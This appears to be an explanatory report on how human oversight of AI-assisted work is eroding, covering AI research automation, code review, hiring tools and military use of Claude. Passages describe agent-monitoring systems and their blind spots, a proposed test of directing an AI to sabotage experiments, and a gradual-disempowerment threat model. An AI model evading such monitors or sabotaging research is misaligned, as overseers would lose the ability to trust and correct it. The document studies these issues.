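| Work that Claude "leads" | Anthropic's AI research and development in which Claude does most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises | 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February |
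| Help for OpenAI's agents | Successful tasks, with an estimated length of four to eight hours, in which a person had to intervene | Over half in September 2026 |

"Leads" is AL4 on a scale from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3 the AI "collaborates", which means it does large parts of a task under close direction. More than 90% of Anthropic's AI research and development was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

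All these figures are self-reported, and none measures whether staff understand the work. Staff may have read every line Claude wrote, or none. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that a person can supervise and approve work that Claude "leads" without understanding it.

The number of interventions comes closest to measuring oversight, but it is ambiguous. Anthropic reports that its staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often for a year, and treats this as evidence that Claude's code works. That may be right, but staff who had become complacent would also intervene less.

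### What happens to review when output doubles

The most detailed evidence on how people cope with large amounts of AI-written code comes from outside the AI industry. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized business software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before the company merges it.

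The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In early 2025 the average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month. By April 2026 the average was 44.3, or 2.09 times as many, and the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. AI was probably not responsible for the whole increase. After allowing for changes that affected all developers in the same month, He and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.46.

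If developers spend the same number of hours on review as before, each request gets 48% of the time it used to get (1 ÷ 2.09). For example, ten hours a month allows 28 minutes each for 21.2 requests, but less than 14 minutes each for 44.3. The company-wide totals give the same result, because the number of requests grew 3.1 times and the number of reviewers 1.5 times (1.5 ÷ 3.1 = 0.48). The median request also grew, from 35 lines to 61, which would leave about 27% of the former time for each line of a typical request.

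He and colleagues did not measure how many hours people spent on review, but they could see how review changed:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by software | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The total number of requests had tripled and the share that no person reviewed had also roughly tripled, so the number that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three requests a month, but approved about twice as many without a comment. A reviewer who approves a request without comment may have read it carefully, but nobody can tell afterwards.

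However, people still reviewed AI-written code. After the target was announced, requests labelled as AI-written were as likely as others to have a human reviewer. They also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging.

The company's quality figures hardly changed. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. Reverts (requests that undo an earlier change) became a slightly smaller share of all requests. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

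This is good evidence that AI did not suddenly fill the company's software with code that broke things immediately. It is weaker evidence that quality held up, because a revert happens only after someone notices a fault. If the number of faults doubled and the share that people noticed halved, the revert rate would stay the same. Faults such as security holes may go unnoticed for years, and developers may fix a fault without reverting the change. The merge rate is even weaker evidence, because the review that decides what gets merged had become more automated.

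Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity. At that rate, an engineer who once spent a tenth of the week on review would have to spend eight-tenths of it to give each line the same attention. That is conceivable, because engineers who no longer type code have more time to read it. One employee in the 2025 study already estimated that at least 70% of the job had become reviewing and revising.

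Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck, and some researchers have stopped reading code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". He added that researchers were losing the ability and the will to take real ownership of model-driven work.

### Two papers that experts rejected

Anyone checking research also has to decide whether an experiment answers the question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further computing power for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

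The agents did all the engineering themselves, including surveying the literature, repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. The graders still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had to find a way to detect when new data no longer resemble the data a model was built for. It tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could help. Viet Nguyen, who graded this paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

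Nguyen had worked on the same problem, so he knew how little the agent had tried. Cohen and Levinthal thought firms gain this kind of knowledge by doing the work. A company that gives all such questions to agents will eventually have fewer people who can grade the answers. Checking this way also takes a lot of expert time. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers because each one needed days of work from an expert in its exact question.

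The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Human reviewers are also an imperfect standard, since two NeurIPS committees that judged the same papers disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Repeating one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, but newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some.

Agents do much better when a task comes with a score. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. It measured the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers, and scored the agents on how much of that gap they closed. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work.

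A company with a reliable score can recognise a good result without following every step. But people had chosen the problem and designed the scoring, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. A company that relies on scores therefore needs people who can tell whether a score measures the right thing.

### Models that check models

Companies are responding to the shortage of reviewers by having AI do more of the checking. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before the company merges them. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of the pull requests AI agents had written in popular open-source projects, though maintainers may have looked at some of these without leaving a comment. AI agents wrote 72% of the comments on the pull requests with a recorded review.

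Experience with the code does not seem to determine how closely people check it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that open-source projects approved joint human and AI contributions faster and with less scrutiny when the human contributor had little ownership of the code than when the contributor was a core member.

Models also produce some of the figures that companies use to judge their own progress. Anthropic acknowledges in its post on the R&D Automation Index that its own models made the ratings. A Claude model also judges whether sessions with Claude Code succeed. Anthropic reports that, by that measure, Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up by 50 percentage points in six months.

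The danger is correlated error, in which the reviewer repeats the mistake made by whoever wrote the code. Suppose a programmer asks a model for code to delete inactive accounts. The company counts an account as inactive after a year without use, but the model's code deletes accounts after a month. If the same model reviews the code, it may apply the same one-month definition and find nothing wrong.

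How much a second check helps depends on how far its mistakes overlap with those of the first. If two checkers each miss a share m of faults, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of faults, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. If their mistakes are unrelated (ρ = 0), 4% of faults get past both. If they always miss the same faults (ρ = 1), 20% get past and the second check adds nothing. At ρ = 0.5, 12% get past, three times as many as with unrelated mistakes. A company that assumes its checks are independent when their mistakes are correlated in this way will overestimate how many faults they catch.

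Models do not always approve their own work. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents that could send their drafts to a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. The copy never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that the human graders found. But both papers were bad, so the researchers could not tell whether the copy could distinguish bad papers from good ones or would have rejected anything.

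The agents also lacked the judgement to act on the useful criticism in these reviews. They gave serious and trivial criticisms similar weight, added caveats instead of changing the research, and paid too much attention to the most lenient of three outside AI reviewers.

Anthropic checked one of its Claude judges for bias. The judge saw how a research session had turned out, then compared the researcher's step with one a model proposed. In 129 cases chosen because the researcher had taken a detour, it preferred the proposal from Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's best model, 64% of the time. In 127 cases where the researcher's step had been good, it preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time. The judge evidently doesn't side with models automatically, but this test cannot reveal mistakes that the judge and the models share.

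There is still a good case for automated checking, partly because there are too many agents for people to watch. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. Monitoring software checks every action before an agent carries it out. It blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions Anthropic analysed from that month. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and sends the 50 most urgent to people.

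People can examine 50 cases properly, but software has chosen those cases, and they are only one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts. An agent could also pass the monitoring while doing poor research, because the monitoring looks for dangerous behaviour.

AI reviewers can also find faults that people miss. Anthropic looked back at the bugs that had caused incidents on its claude.ai website and estimated that an automated Claude review of every change would have caught about a third of them. That is a substantial gain, because all these bugs had got past the company's earlier checks. But Anthropic describes them as mistakes that its engineers had missed in code they wrote. Claude may be worse at finding faults in its own code, because the author and the checker are then more likely to share a misunderstanding.

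A company could test how well it can still check AI-written code by planting faults in it. Bodkin and colleagues describe a related test, proposed by Chan and colleagues, in which a company directs an AI system to sabotage experiments and sees whether its oversight detects the sabotage. A company could also have a competitor's model review the code. The two models should make fewer of the same mistakes, though they may still share some if they learned from similar data.

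### What outside evaluators would add

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to having outside evaluators work inside their companies. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access to processes, systems and data comparable to what employees have. Raj adds in *AI is now building AI* that the evaluators are to verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key metrics.

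Outsiders could rate a sample of the work behind the R&D Automation Index themselves. If their ratings matched Claude's, the 26% figure would be much more credible. Outsiders are also freer to reach a conclusion the company dislikes, provided they can publish it and the company cannot replace them.

Outside criticism has already been useful with less access. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, examined part of a risk report Anthropic had published in February. METR cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like the one in the report. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. METR based this version of its review on changes it expected Anthropic to make.

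So far these are mostly promises. On 17 September Anthropic still described the evaluators as a plan, and in October Bodkin and colleagues still called both companies' arrangements commitments. It is too early to judge how much the evaluators will see or what they will be free to report.

Bodkin and colleagues propose that evaluators directly test whether staff understand what they approve, because access alone will not show this. In a "comprehension audit", auditors pick a piece of research and question the people responsible for it for up to 90 minutes. Without help from AI, at least one person must be able to explain each important part, including how the code behaves and why the team made its main choices. Nobody has to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, because often no one in the field can. If the team fails, the company must hold back any release that depends on the work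 until the team has fixed the problem.

The audits rely on sampling. If a share f of all contributions would fail, the chance that n randomly chosen audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 25% of contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. A few audits each quarter could reveal a widespread loss of understanding but would easily miss one confined to a single team. Bodkin and colleagues also expect staff to prepare better if they know they may face questions. They cite experiments by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

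These audits would come close to measuring unaided performance in the companies that have handed the most work to AI. But they are only a proposal, and the auditors would need expertise similar to that of the people they question. People who understand their work can still overlook a fault in it, so the company would have to measure separately how well it can check its work.

### Would competition reward a company that stopped checking?

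Even a company that knows how to check its work may decide that checking takes too long. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that competition could remove human judgement from institutions without any AI system seizing power. Companies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people to do their work, and those people can object or refuse. Once AI does a job better or more cheaply, an organisation that keeps people in the job falls behind one that doesn't. Each replacement may be reasonable on its own, but people gradually lose influence over the institution. They also lose the means to reverse this, because economic power shapes politics and culture.

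Code review is an obvious place for competitive pressure to appear, because a company whose staff read every change will release its next model later than one whose staff do not. Anthropic thinks that more time to deal with AI's implications would probably be good, but that a pause by one company would mainly change which company was in front. It says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

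The company that He and colleagues studied shows how this can happen inside a firm. Management set and tracked a target for merged requests, while review became thinner though no one had set that as a goal. However, the study did not examine competition between firms, and the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* is theoretical.

The main reply is that people can control how a job is done without doing it themselves. If AI systems reliably do what their owners want, the owners can have them explain their work, look for faults and warn of problems, as directors already do with employees whose work they could not do themselves. Mistakes also hurt firms, so a company that checks too little should lose customers to one that checks enough. Kulveit and colleagues answer that obedient AI systems would not solve the problem, because competition would still push their owners to put growth or profit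 ahead of other people's interests.

The reply is most convincing where mistakes show up quickly and harm the company itself. When a bug takes claude.ai offline, Anthropic soon knows and has a strong reason to prevent another. The reply is weaker for research on new models. Bodkin and colleagues warn that a flaw in research code can pass into a trained model, where it may be impossible to detect and can be removed only by training the model again. Much of the harm might also fall on people outside the company. In such cases, checking less can save the company money long before it learns what it has missed.

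Governments or an agreement between companies could change these incentives by requiring every developer to check its work. Ghaffary reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for government regulation and a broader slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia argued that companies could pace themselves safely, and President Trump rejected new rules. Without rules, each company will decide whether to keep its evaluators, including when they report something that would delay a release.

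## Recruiters whose AI sets the criteria

People chose the research problem that Anthropic's agents worked on and designed the scoring. Some recruiters hand that earlier step to AI. They use generative AI to draft the job description, the criteria and a summary of each interview, then make the final choice themselves. The AI now does much of the interpretation, though the recruiters generally believe they are still in charge.

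### Where AI entered the work

Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 recruiting professionals in the United States between September and December 2025. They recruited 19 of them by messaging 560 people on LinkedIn. All 22 had used generative AI in hiring, in their current job or a recent one, and those who reported their experience had between one and 27 years. In interviews lasting about an hour, the researchers asked participants to reconstruct their most recent hire.

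Recruitment usually has five stages: designing the job, finding candidates, screening applications, interviewing and making an offer. The researchers also examined recruitment software and found AI features for the first four.

A recruitment director with 27 years' experience described how his team designs a job. They record a conversation with the manager who has the vacancy, and Google's Gemini transcribes it and sorts it into themes. From this the team gets interview questions and a rubric, a scoring sheet listing what interviewers should assess. He said they didn't have to do much beyond that.

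Other recruiters relied on AI later in the process. One put an AI summary of each interview into the candidate's file for the hiring manager, and said people very rarely went back to the transcript. Another used an AI agent to screen applicants, and said she moved the 15% it approved to the next stage "almost blindly".

Most of them still felt in control. The director said his company did not use AI for any "real decisions in hiring". The recruiter with the screening agent felt in control because she was responsible for the result and the agent did only what she told it to. But she never looked at some of the applicants it rejected, so she could not have a view on whether they should have been rejected.

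### How criteria can settle the outcome

In an invented example, a bicycle factory needs a workshop manager. The production manager talks to a recruiter for half an hour, mostly about machines that break down at night. An AI system turns the conversation into a job description, which asks for five years' experience in manufacturing. A woman who has run a hospital's repair workshop reads it and does not apply, so nobody at the factory rejects her or learns that she was available.

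The system then writes a rubric with three criteria. Nobody has mentioned how much each one matters, so it gives them equal weight. Two candidates reach the final round, and the interviewers score them out of five:

| Criterion | Asha | Ben | Weight in the AI's rubric | Weight the production manager would have chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing machines | 5 | 3 | one third | 50% |
| Leading a shift | 4 | 4 | one third | 40% |
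| Presenting to senior managers | 2 | 5 | one third | 10% |
| **Weighted score** | | | **Asha 3.7, Ben 4.0** | **Asha 4.3, Ben 3.6** |

Finally, the system summarises the interviews under the rubric's three headings. Asha had explained how she halved breakdowns by changing what each shift tells the next, but this fits none of the headings, so the summary omits it. The production manager reads half a page on each candidate, sees that Ben is ahead and chooses him. She could have chosen Asha, but nothing she read gave her a reason to.

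A colleague who checked the file would find that the interviewers had scored both candidates accurately and added up the scores correctly. To find the fault, the colleague would have to ask whether the rubric describes the job, and answering that takes some idea of the job that did not come from the rubric. The recruiter might once have formed that idea while writing the rubric.

Something similar happened to the director's team. They used an AI-written rubric without reviewing it, and it contained a criterion that did not belong. It was in the middle of the list, as item seven, and the team "didn't notice it", so they ranked candidates inappropriately. The mistake came to light when they asked the director whether they should have asked candidates about that item.

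An AI system may also bring its own opinions to a rubric. *BiasLab* (2026) tested language models on disputed workplace questions, including remote work and gaps in employment history, and found that their answers leaned consistently to one side. The models also uniformly favoured AI in hiring, so an employer should not ask one whether to adopt it.

People write bad rubrics too, and many copy an old job description without thinking. Surati and colleagues did not compare AI-written rubrics with human-written ones, or follow candidates to see who would have got the job without the AI's criteria. Their interviews are good evidence that AI now shapes the criteria at some employers, but cannot show how often this changes who gets hired.

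The change can also be for the better. A chief executive said she had not wanted to hire an applicant whom someone on her team already knew. ChatGPT shortlisted the applicant, who did very well in a take-home test, and the chief executive hired her.

### Recruiters' own skills

Of the recruiters who stated their experience, the most junior had one year in the job. She said she never wanted to be unable to do her work without ChatGPT, and she was trying to become less dependent on it in case she lost access. When the interviewers asked whether there was any task she should not give to AI, she could not think of one. More experienced recruiters named such tasks. One did not trust AI at all for screening, and another wanted no AI in interviews.

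Another recruiter used ChatGPT to write screening questions about technologies she did not understand. She said she would know much more if somebody trained her, and compared herself to a person reading from a prompter. She is missing the chance to build this knowledge, which directly affects whom the company hires because she cannot tell whether a fluent answer is a good one.

The same recruiter had also learned from AI. She pasted in job descriptions and asked for plain-language explanations, which helped her talk to candidates who would hang up if she mispronounced the name of a technology. Another recruiter, with 15 years' experience, had learned Excel from ChatGPT, which wrote formulas for her and explained why they failed. She had used the system as a teacher, as had the programmers who asked for explanations as well as code, and could now write a lookup formula herself.

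Applicants' use of AI is also changing recruiters' work. Recruiters described receiving huge numbers of applications, many of them irrelevant, and CVs that matched the job description suspiciously closely. Several responded by relying more on instinct and cultural fit. This restores some independence from the software, but a recruiter who distrusts both the CV and the AI's reading of it has little other evidence to use. Surati and colleagues also warn that judgements of cultural fit are a well-known route for bias.

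Nobody tested the recruiters' skills with the AI switched off. The interviewers asked participants directly whether they felt they had lost skills, which may have prompted some of the answers. Three participants withheld details because of company policy. But participants had reasons to hide any dependence on AI, and several described it anyway.

### Do people correct a biased recommendation?

The usual safeguard is a person who reviews what the AI recommends. Wilson, Sim and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this with 528 people recruited online in the United States. Each participant saw a job description and five male candidates, and had four minutes to choose three for interview. Four candidates were qualified, and the researchers had tested the CVs beforehand to make sure these four were about equally good. Two of them were White and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic, depending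 on the version. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified and was included to check that participants were paying attention.

Participants did this four times, first without AI and then with recommendations that were balanced, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers invented the recommendations but based the moderate bias on how real language models had ranked CVs. Participants had to choose three candidates, so the researchers measured how often participants chose both White candidates and only one of the others.

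| AI recommendation | Chose both White candidates, high-status jobs | Chose both White candidates, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favoured White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Always favoured White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favoured the others | 25% | 23% |
| Always favoured the others | 9% | 14% |

When the AI was moderately biased, people chose White candidates about as often as it recommended them. Even those who thought the recommendations were poor followed them to some extent. For high-status jobs, they were 44.6% less likely to prefer White candidates when the AI always favoured the other candidates than when they had no AI. Hiring experience made no detectable difference.

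However, the participants were not professional recruiters, and they lost nothing by following the AI. The candidates were equally qualified, so a recommendation could break the tie, and someone looking at a single set of five could hardly tell that the AI was biased. The participants had little contrary evidence to ignore, so this is weaker than automation bias in the strict sense. The experiment shows how bias passes through a reviewer who has no strong view, which is common when there are hundreds of applications.

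*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports a larger experiment that produced a different pattern. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre and a Spanish university recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Half chose whom to hire and half chose whom to lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done.

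One group had no AI. A second had a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" system that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on this system might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals took little notice of either system. Even when one applicant's grade was well above the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. But even this small influence changed whom they favoured overall. Without AI, they tended to favour women. With the fair system this preference disappeared, and with the generic one they discriminated against women.

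Participants in the two experiments followed AI to different degrees, probably because the tasks differed. Gaudeul's professionals had stated their own preferences before they saw any recommendation, and the applicants differed in age, income, education and interview score, so the professionals had reasons of their own to disagree with the AI. Wilson's participants had few such reasons. But neither group reliably corrected the bias. Gaudeul's professionals often disagreed with the discriminatory system, but they were as likely to follow it as the fair one, so their disagreement doesn't show that they could catch its errors, which would require rejecting bad advice more often than good advice.

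Neither experiment involved a rubric or job description written by AI. In both, people knew they were seeing a recommendation and could compare it with the candidates' details. The recruiters in *Resume-ing Control* often had no such signal, so bias in the criteria is probably harder to catch, though nobody seems to have tested this.

### When many employers use one system

An applicant wrongly rejected by one employer can usually try another. This protection depends on employers making different mistakes. Suppose ten employers each reject 70% of applicants. If their decisions are independent, all ten reject 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 2.8%, of applicants. If all ten use the same system and follow its recommendations, the share is 70%.

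| How ten employers decide | Applicants rejected everywhere |
|---|---|
| All independently | 2.8% |
| Five share one system, five decide independently | 11.8% |
| Five share one system, five share another | 49% |
| All share one system | 70% |

In every row, applicants average three acceptances. When employers decide independently, most applicants get between one and five, but when all employers share one verdict, 30% of applicants get ten and the rest get none. No single employer would notice the difference, because each still rejects 70% of its applicants.

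Real employers never decide fully independently of one another, and some applicants deserve rejection everywhere. Any competent recruiter would reject a person with no medical training for a surgeon's post. Shared rejection is harmful when it comes from a shared error, which is harder to observe than the rejection itself.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) analysed data from a single supplier of hiring algorithms and found that more applicants were rejected by every employer they applied to than would be expected if the employers had decided independently. The paper applied the same calculation to an earlier study in which researchers sent made-up applications to 108 US employers that did not share a screening procedure. In that study, the share of applicants rejected everywhere was close to what independent decisions would produce.

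This is the best direct evidence that a shared supplier produces shared outcomes, but the comparison may exaggerate the effect because the made-up CVs were designed to be equally appealing. Real applicants vary in quality, so employers would agree about many of them even without common software. The result also does not show how many of the shared rejections were mistakes.

Employers also may not know how similar their AI systems are, because two recruitment products can run on the same language model. For this reason, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used real CVs and job descriptions to simulate both employers that all used the same model and employers that used different models from one company.

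### Why each firm may still adopt it

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, asked whether a shared algorithm can do harm even when it is more accurate than people and nothing unexpected happens. In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiters or an algorithm available to both. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

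They proved that, under two conditions, there is always some algorithm that is more accurate than the recruiters but leaves both firms with worse hires on average than if neither had adopted it. Each firm still does better by adopting it, whatever the other firm does. The first condition is that when two independent rankings put different people first, the person at the top of either ranking is better on average than the person ranked second on it. The second is that the firm hiring second does better when the firm hiring first has used a less accurate ranking.

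A simplified, invented example shows how the trap works. Two firms are hiring, and one candidate is outstanding. Each firm's own recruiters recognise her ability half the time, independently of the other firm's. A shared algorithm recognises it 70% of the time. A firm that misses it ranks her too low to hire her.

| | Chance that firm A hires her | Chance that firm B hires her | Chance that either does |
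|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their own recruiters | 37.5% | 37.5% | 75% |
| Only firm A uses the algorithm | 52.5% | 32.5% | 85% |
| Both use the algorithm | 35% | 35% | 70% |

If firm A switches to the algorithm, its chance of hiring her rises from 37.5% to 52.5%, while firm B's falls to 32.5%. Firm B can then raise its chance to 35% by switching too, but this leaves both firms below the 37.5% they started with. With separate recruiters, the second firm could correct the first one's mistake, so both missed her only 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5), compared with 30% when they share the algorithm. The best result comes when the firms use different methods, but neither wants to keep the less accurate one.

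In this example, the trap exists only if the algorithm recognises her between about 67% and 75% of the time. At 80%, both firms gain from sharing it. Even within that range the loss is small, and later work suggests the same holds more generally. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that letting firms choose whether to adopt a common system can reduce the overall quality of hiring only modestly. It adds that one algorithm could combine the information from many separate ones and match or beat them. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related model and also finds no grave risk to overall welfare.

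If firms that share a score all interview the top scorers, they compete for the same few people, and every applicant gets the same answer everywhere. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that results can improve greatly when firms take account of what the others will do. For example, a less famous employer might interview people slightly further down the list, whom it has a better chance of hiring.

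These replies are convincing about the average quality of hiring. They are less convincing about people whom a shared system misjudges, because a combined algorithm that is right more often still gives each person only one verdict. They also don't help an employer find out whether the system is right. If all its competitors use the same system, the employer cannot learn from a rival's success with someone it turned down.

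### What EU law asks of employers

The EU's AI Act classifies systems for recruiting, filtering and evaluating candidates as high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that supplies such a system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer, here the employer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027.

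Article 14 also names automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of it. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the legal consequences and describe the division of responsibility between providers and deployers as asymmetric. The provider has to make awareness possible, but the employer decides how many applications a recruiter must get through in an hour.

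Knowing an AI system's flaws is unlikely to stop recruiters from following it. Gaudeul's professionals knew that the generic system considered gender and nationality, but they followed it as often as the fair one. In Wilson's experiment, people followed the AI even when they had a low opinion of it. Participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status became about 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype. However, the individual comparisons behind this figure were not statistically significant.

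A person with the authority to override a system also needs grounds to do it. In the bicycle factory, the production manager had every power that Article 14 lists and still had no reason to choose Asha. The Act may not cover the system that wrote the rubric, because some systems that only do preparatory work for an assessment are exempt. An employer could argue that drafting criteria is preparatory, although in the example the criteria determined who got the job. Surati and colleagues see a similar gap in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a person makes the final choice, that right may not apply, however much AI has shaped the information they used.

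More human discretion does not always improve hiring either. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI in recruitment, cites a study of 15 service firms that used job tests. Managers who appeared to make more exceptions to the test results hired people who did worse on average. A rule that encouraged recruiters to override the software could therefore make hiring worse unless they had information the software lacked.

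Naming an overseer therefore makes somebody answerable, but the overseer's judgement is independent only if they form a view before seeing the AI's. Surati and colleagues suggest that recruiters should have to explain their own reasoning before they see automated content. An employer could apply this to criteria by asking the hiring manager to write down the three things that matter most in the job, and how much each matters, before anyone opens the AI's draft. This would have revealed the mistake at the bicycle factory in a few minutes. *Resume-ing Control* did not test the idea, so its effect on real hiring is unknown.

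An employer can measure oversight as well. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* proposes randomised comparisons between people working alone and people given different kinds of AI advice, recording how long they take, how often they correct the system and how serious the remaining errors are. The employer could also have recruiters assess a random sample of rejected applications without seeing the AI's verdict. At Jobindex, a job site described in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), recruiters see a list of recommended candidates before they search for others, but they may skip the list, so some unaided work can be compared with the rest. But Jobindex does not find out whether employers hire the people its recruiters contact, so nobody can tell which method finds better employees. Gaudeul's professionals likewise complained that they got no feedback on whether they or the AI had been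 right.

### Who answers for the supplier's software?

American courts are considering whether the supplier shares responsibility. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley claims that employers using software from Workday, a large supplier of personnel systems, rejected him for more than 100 jobs. He sued Workday, not the employers, for race, age and disability discrimination. Workday denies the claim and argues that its customers control their own hiring.

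In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. She reasoned that, on the facts Mobley alleged, the software did more than apply the employers' criteria mechanically, because it recommended some applicants and rejected others. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

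The agency theory would give suppliers a reason to look for errors that no single employer can see. A supplier with hundreds of customers has the data to discover that the same applicants are failing everywhere. But the theory fits screening software better than a general-purpose chatbot. A company whose chatbot drafts a rubric doesn't recommend or reject applicants, and a rejected applicant may be able to hold only the employer responsible.

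## The US military and Claude: who controls a system that decisions rest on

In February 2026 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, decided to replace Claude after Anthropic refused to let the military use it for two purposes. The department allowed up to six months for the change. It also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a term more often associated with foreign adversaries. Two federal courts have since ruled on the label, one in Anthropic's favour and one in the department's.

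Anthropic and the department each wanted to decide what the software should do. The courts did not have to decide whether military staff could still do the work without it.

### Perceiving, understanding and projecting

Military staff call their grasp of what is happening around them "situational awareness". In *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995), the engineer Mica Endsley divided it into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next.

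Suppose an officer is watching a river that an enemy may want to cross. She perceives twelve trucks on a road. She understands that they are carrying bridge sections to a unit near the bank, and she projects a crossing within two days. She must then decide whether to attack the trucks, move her own troops or wait, a step Endsley treated separately. An error at one level carries into the levels above it. If nobody tells the officer about the bridge sections, she will assume the trucks carry ordinary supplies and expect no crossing, however well she reasons.

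The Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds for the Defense Department, helps at all three levels, but least with projection. For perception, its image-recognition software picks out possible vehicles and other objects in satellite and drone images. It also puts these detections on a shared map with other intelligence, which helps staff understand how they relate. Staff can use the map to compare possible responses, but they still have to work out what the enemy will do next.

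A language model can take over more of the upper two levels. It can condense hundreds of reports into a page and suggest what the other side may be planning. An officer who reads only that page bases her decisions on facts she did not select, like the purchasing officer who relied on a summary of her supplier's records.

### What the military used Claude for

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which decided one of the two lawsuits. Since March 2025 the Defense Department has used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Its terms of use were looser than the commercial ones and allowed the military to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out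 offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines attack people without a human deciding on each attack.

At first, the department did not see these limits as a danger. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

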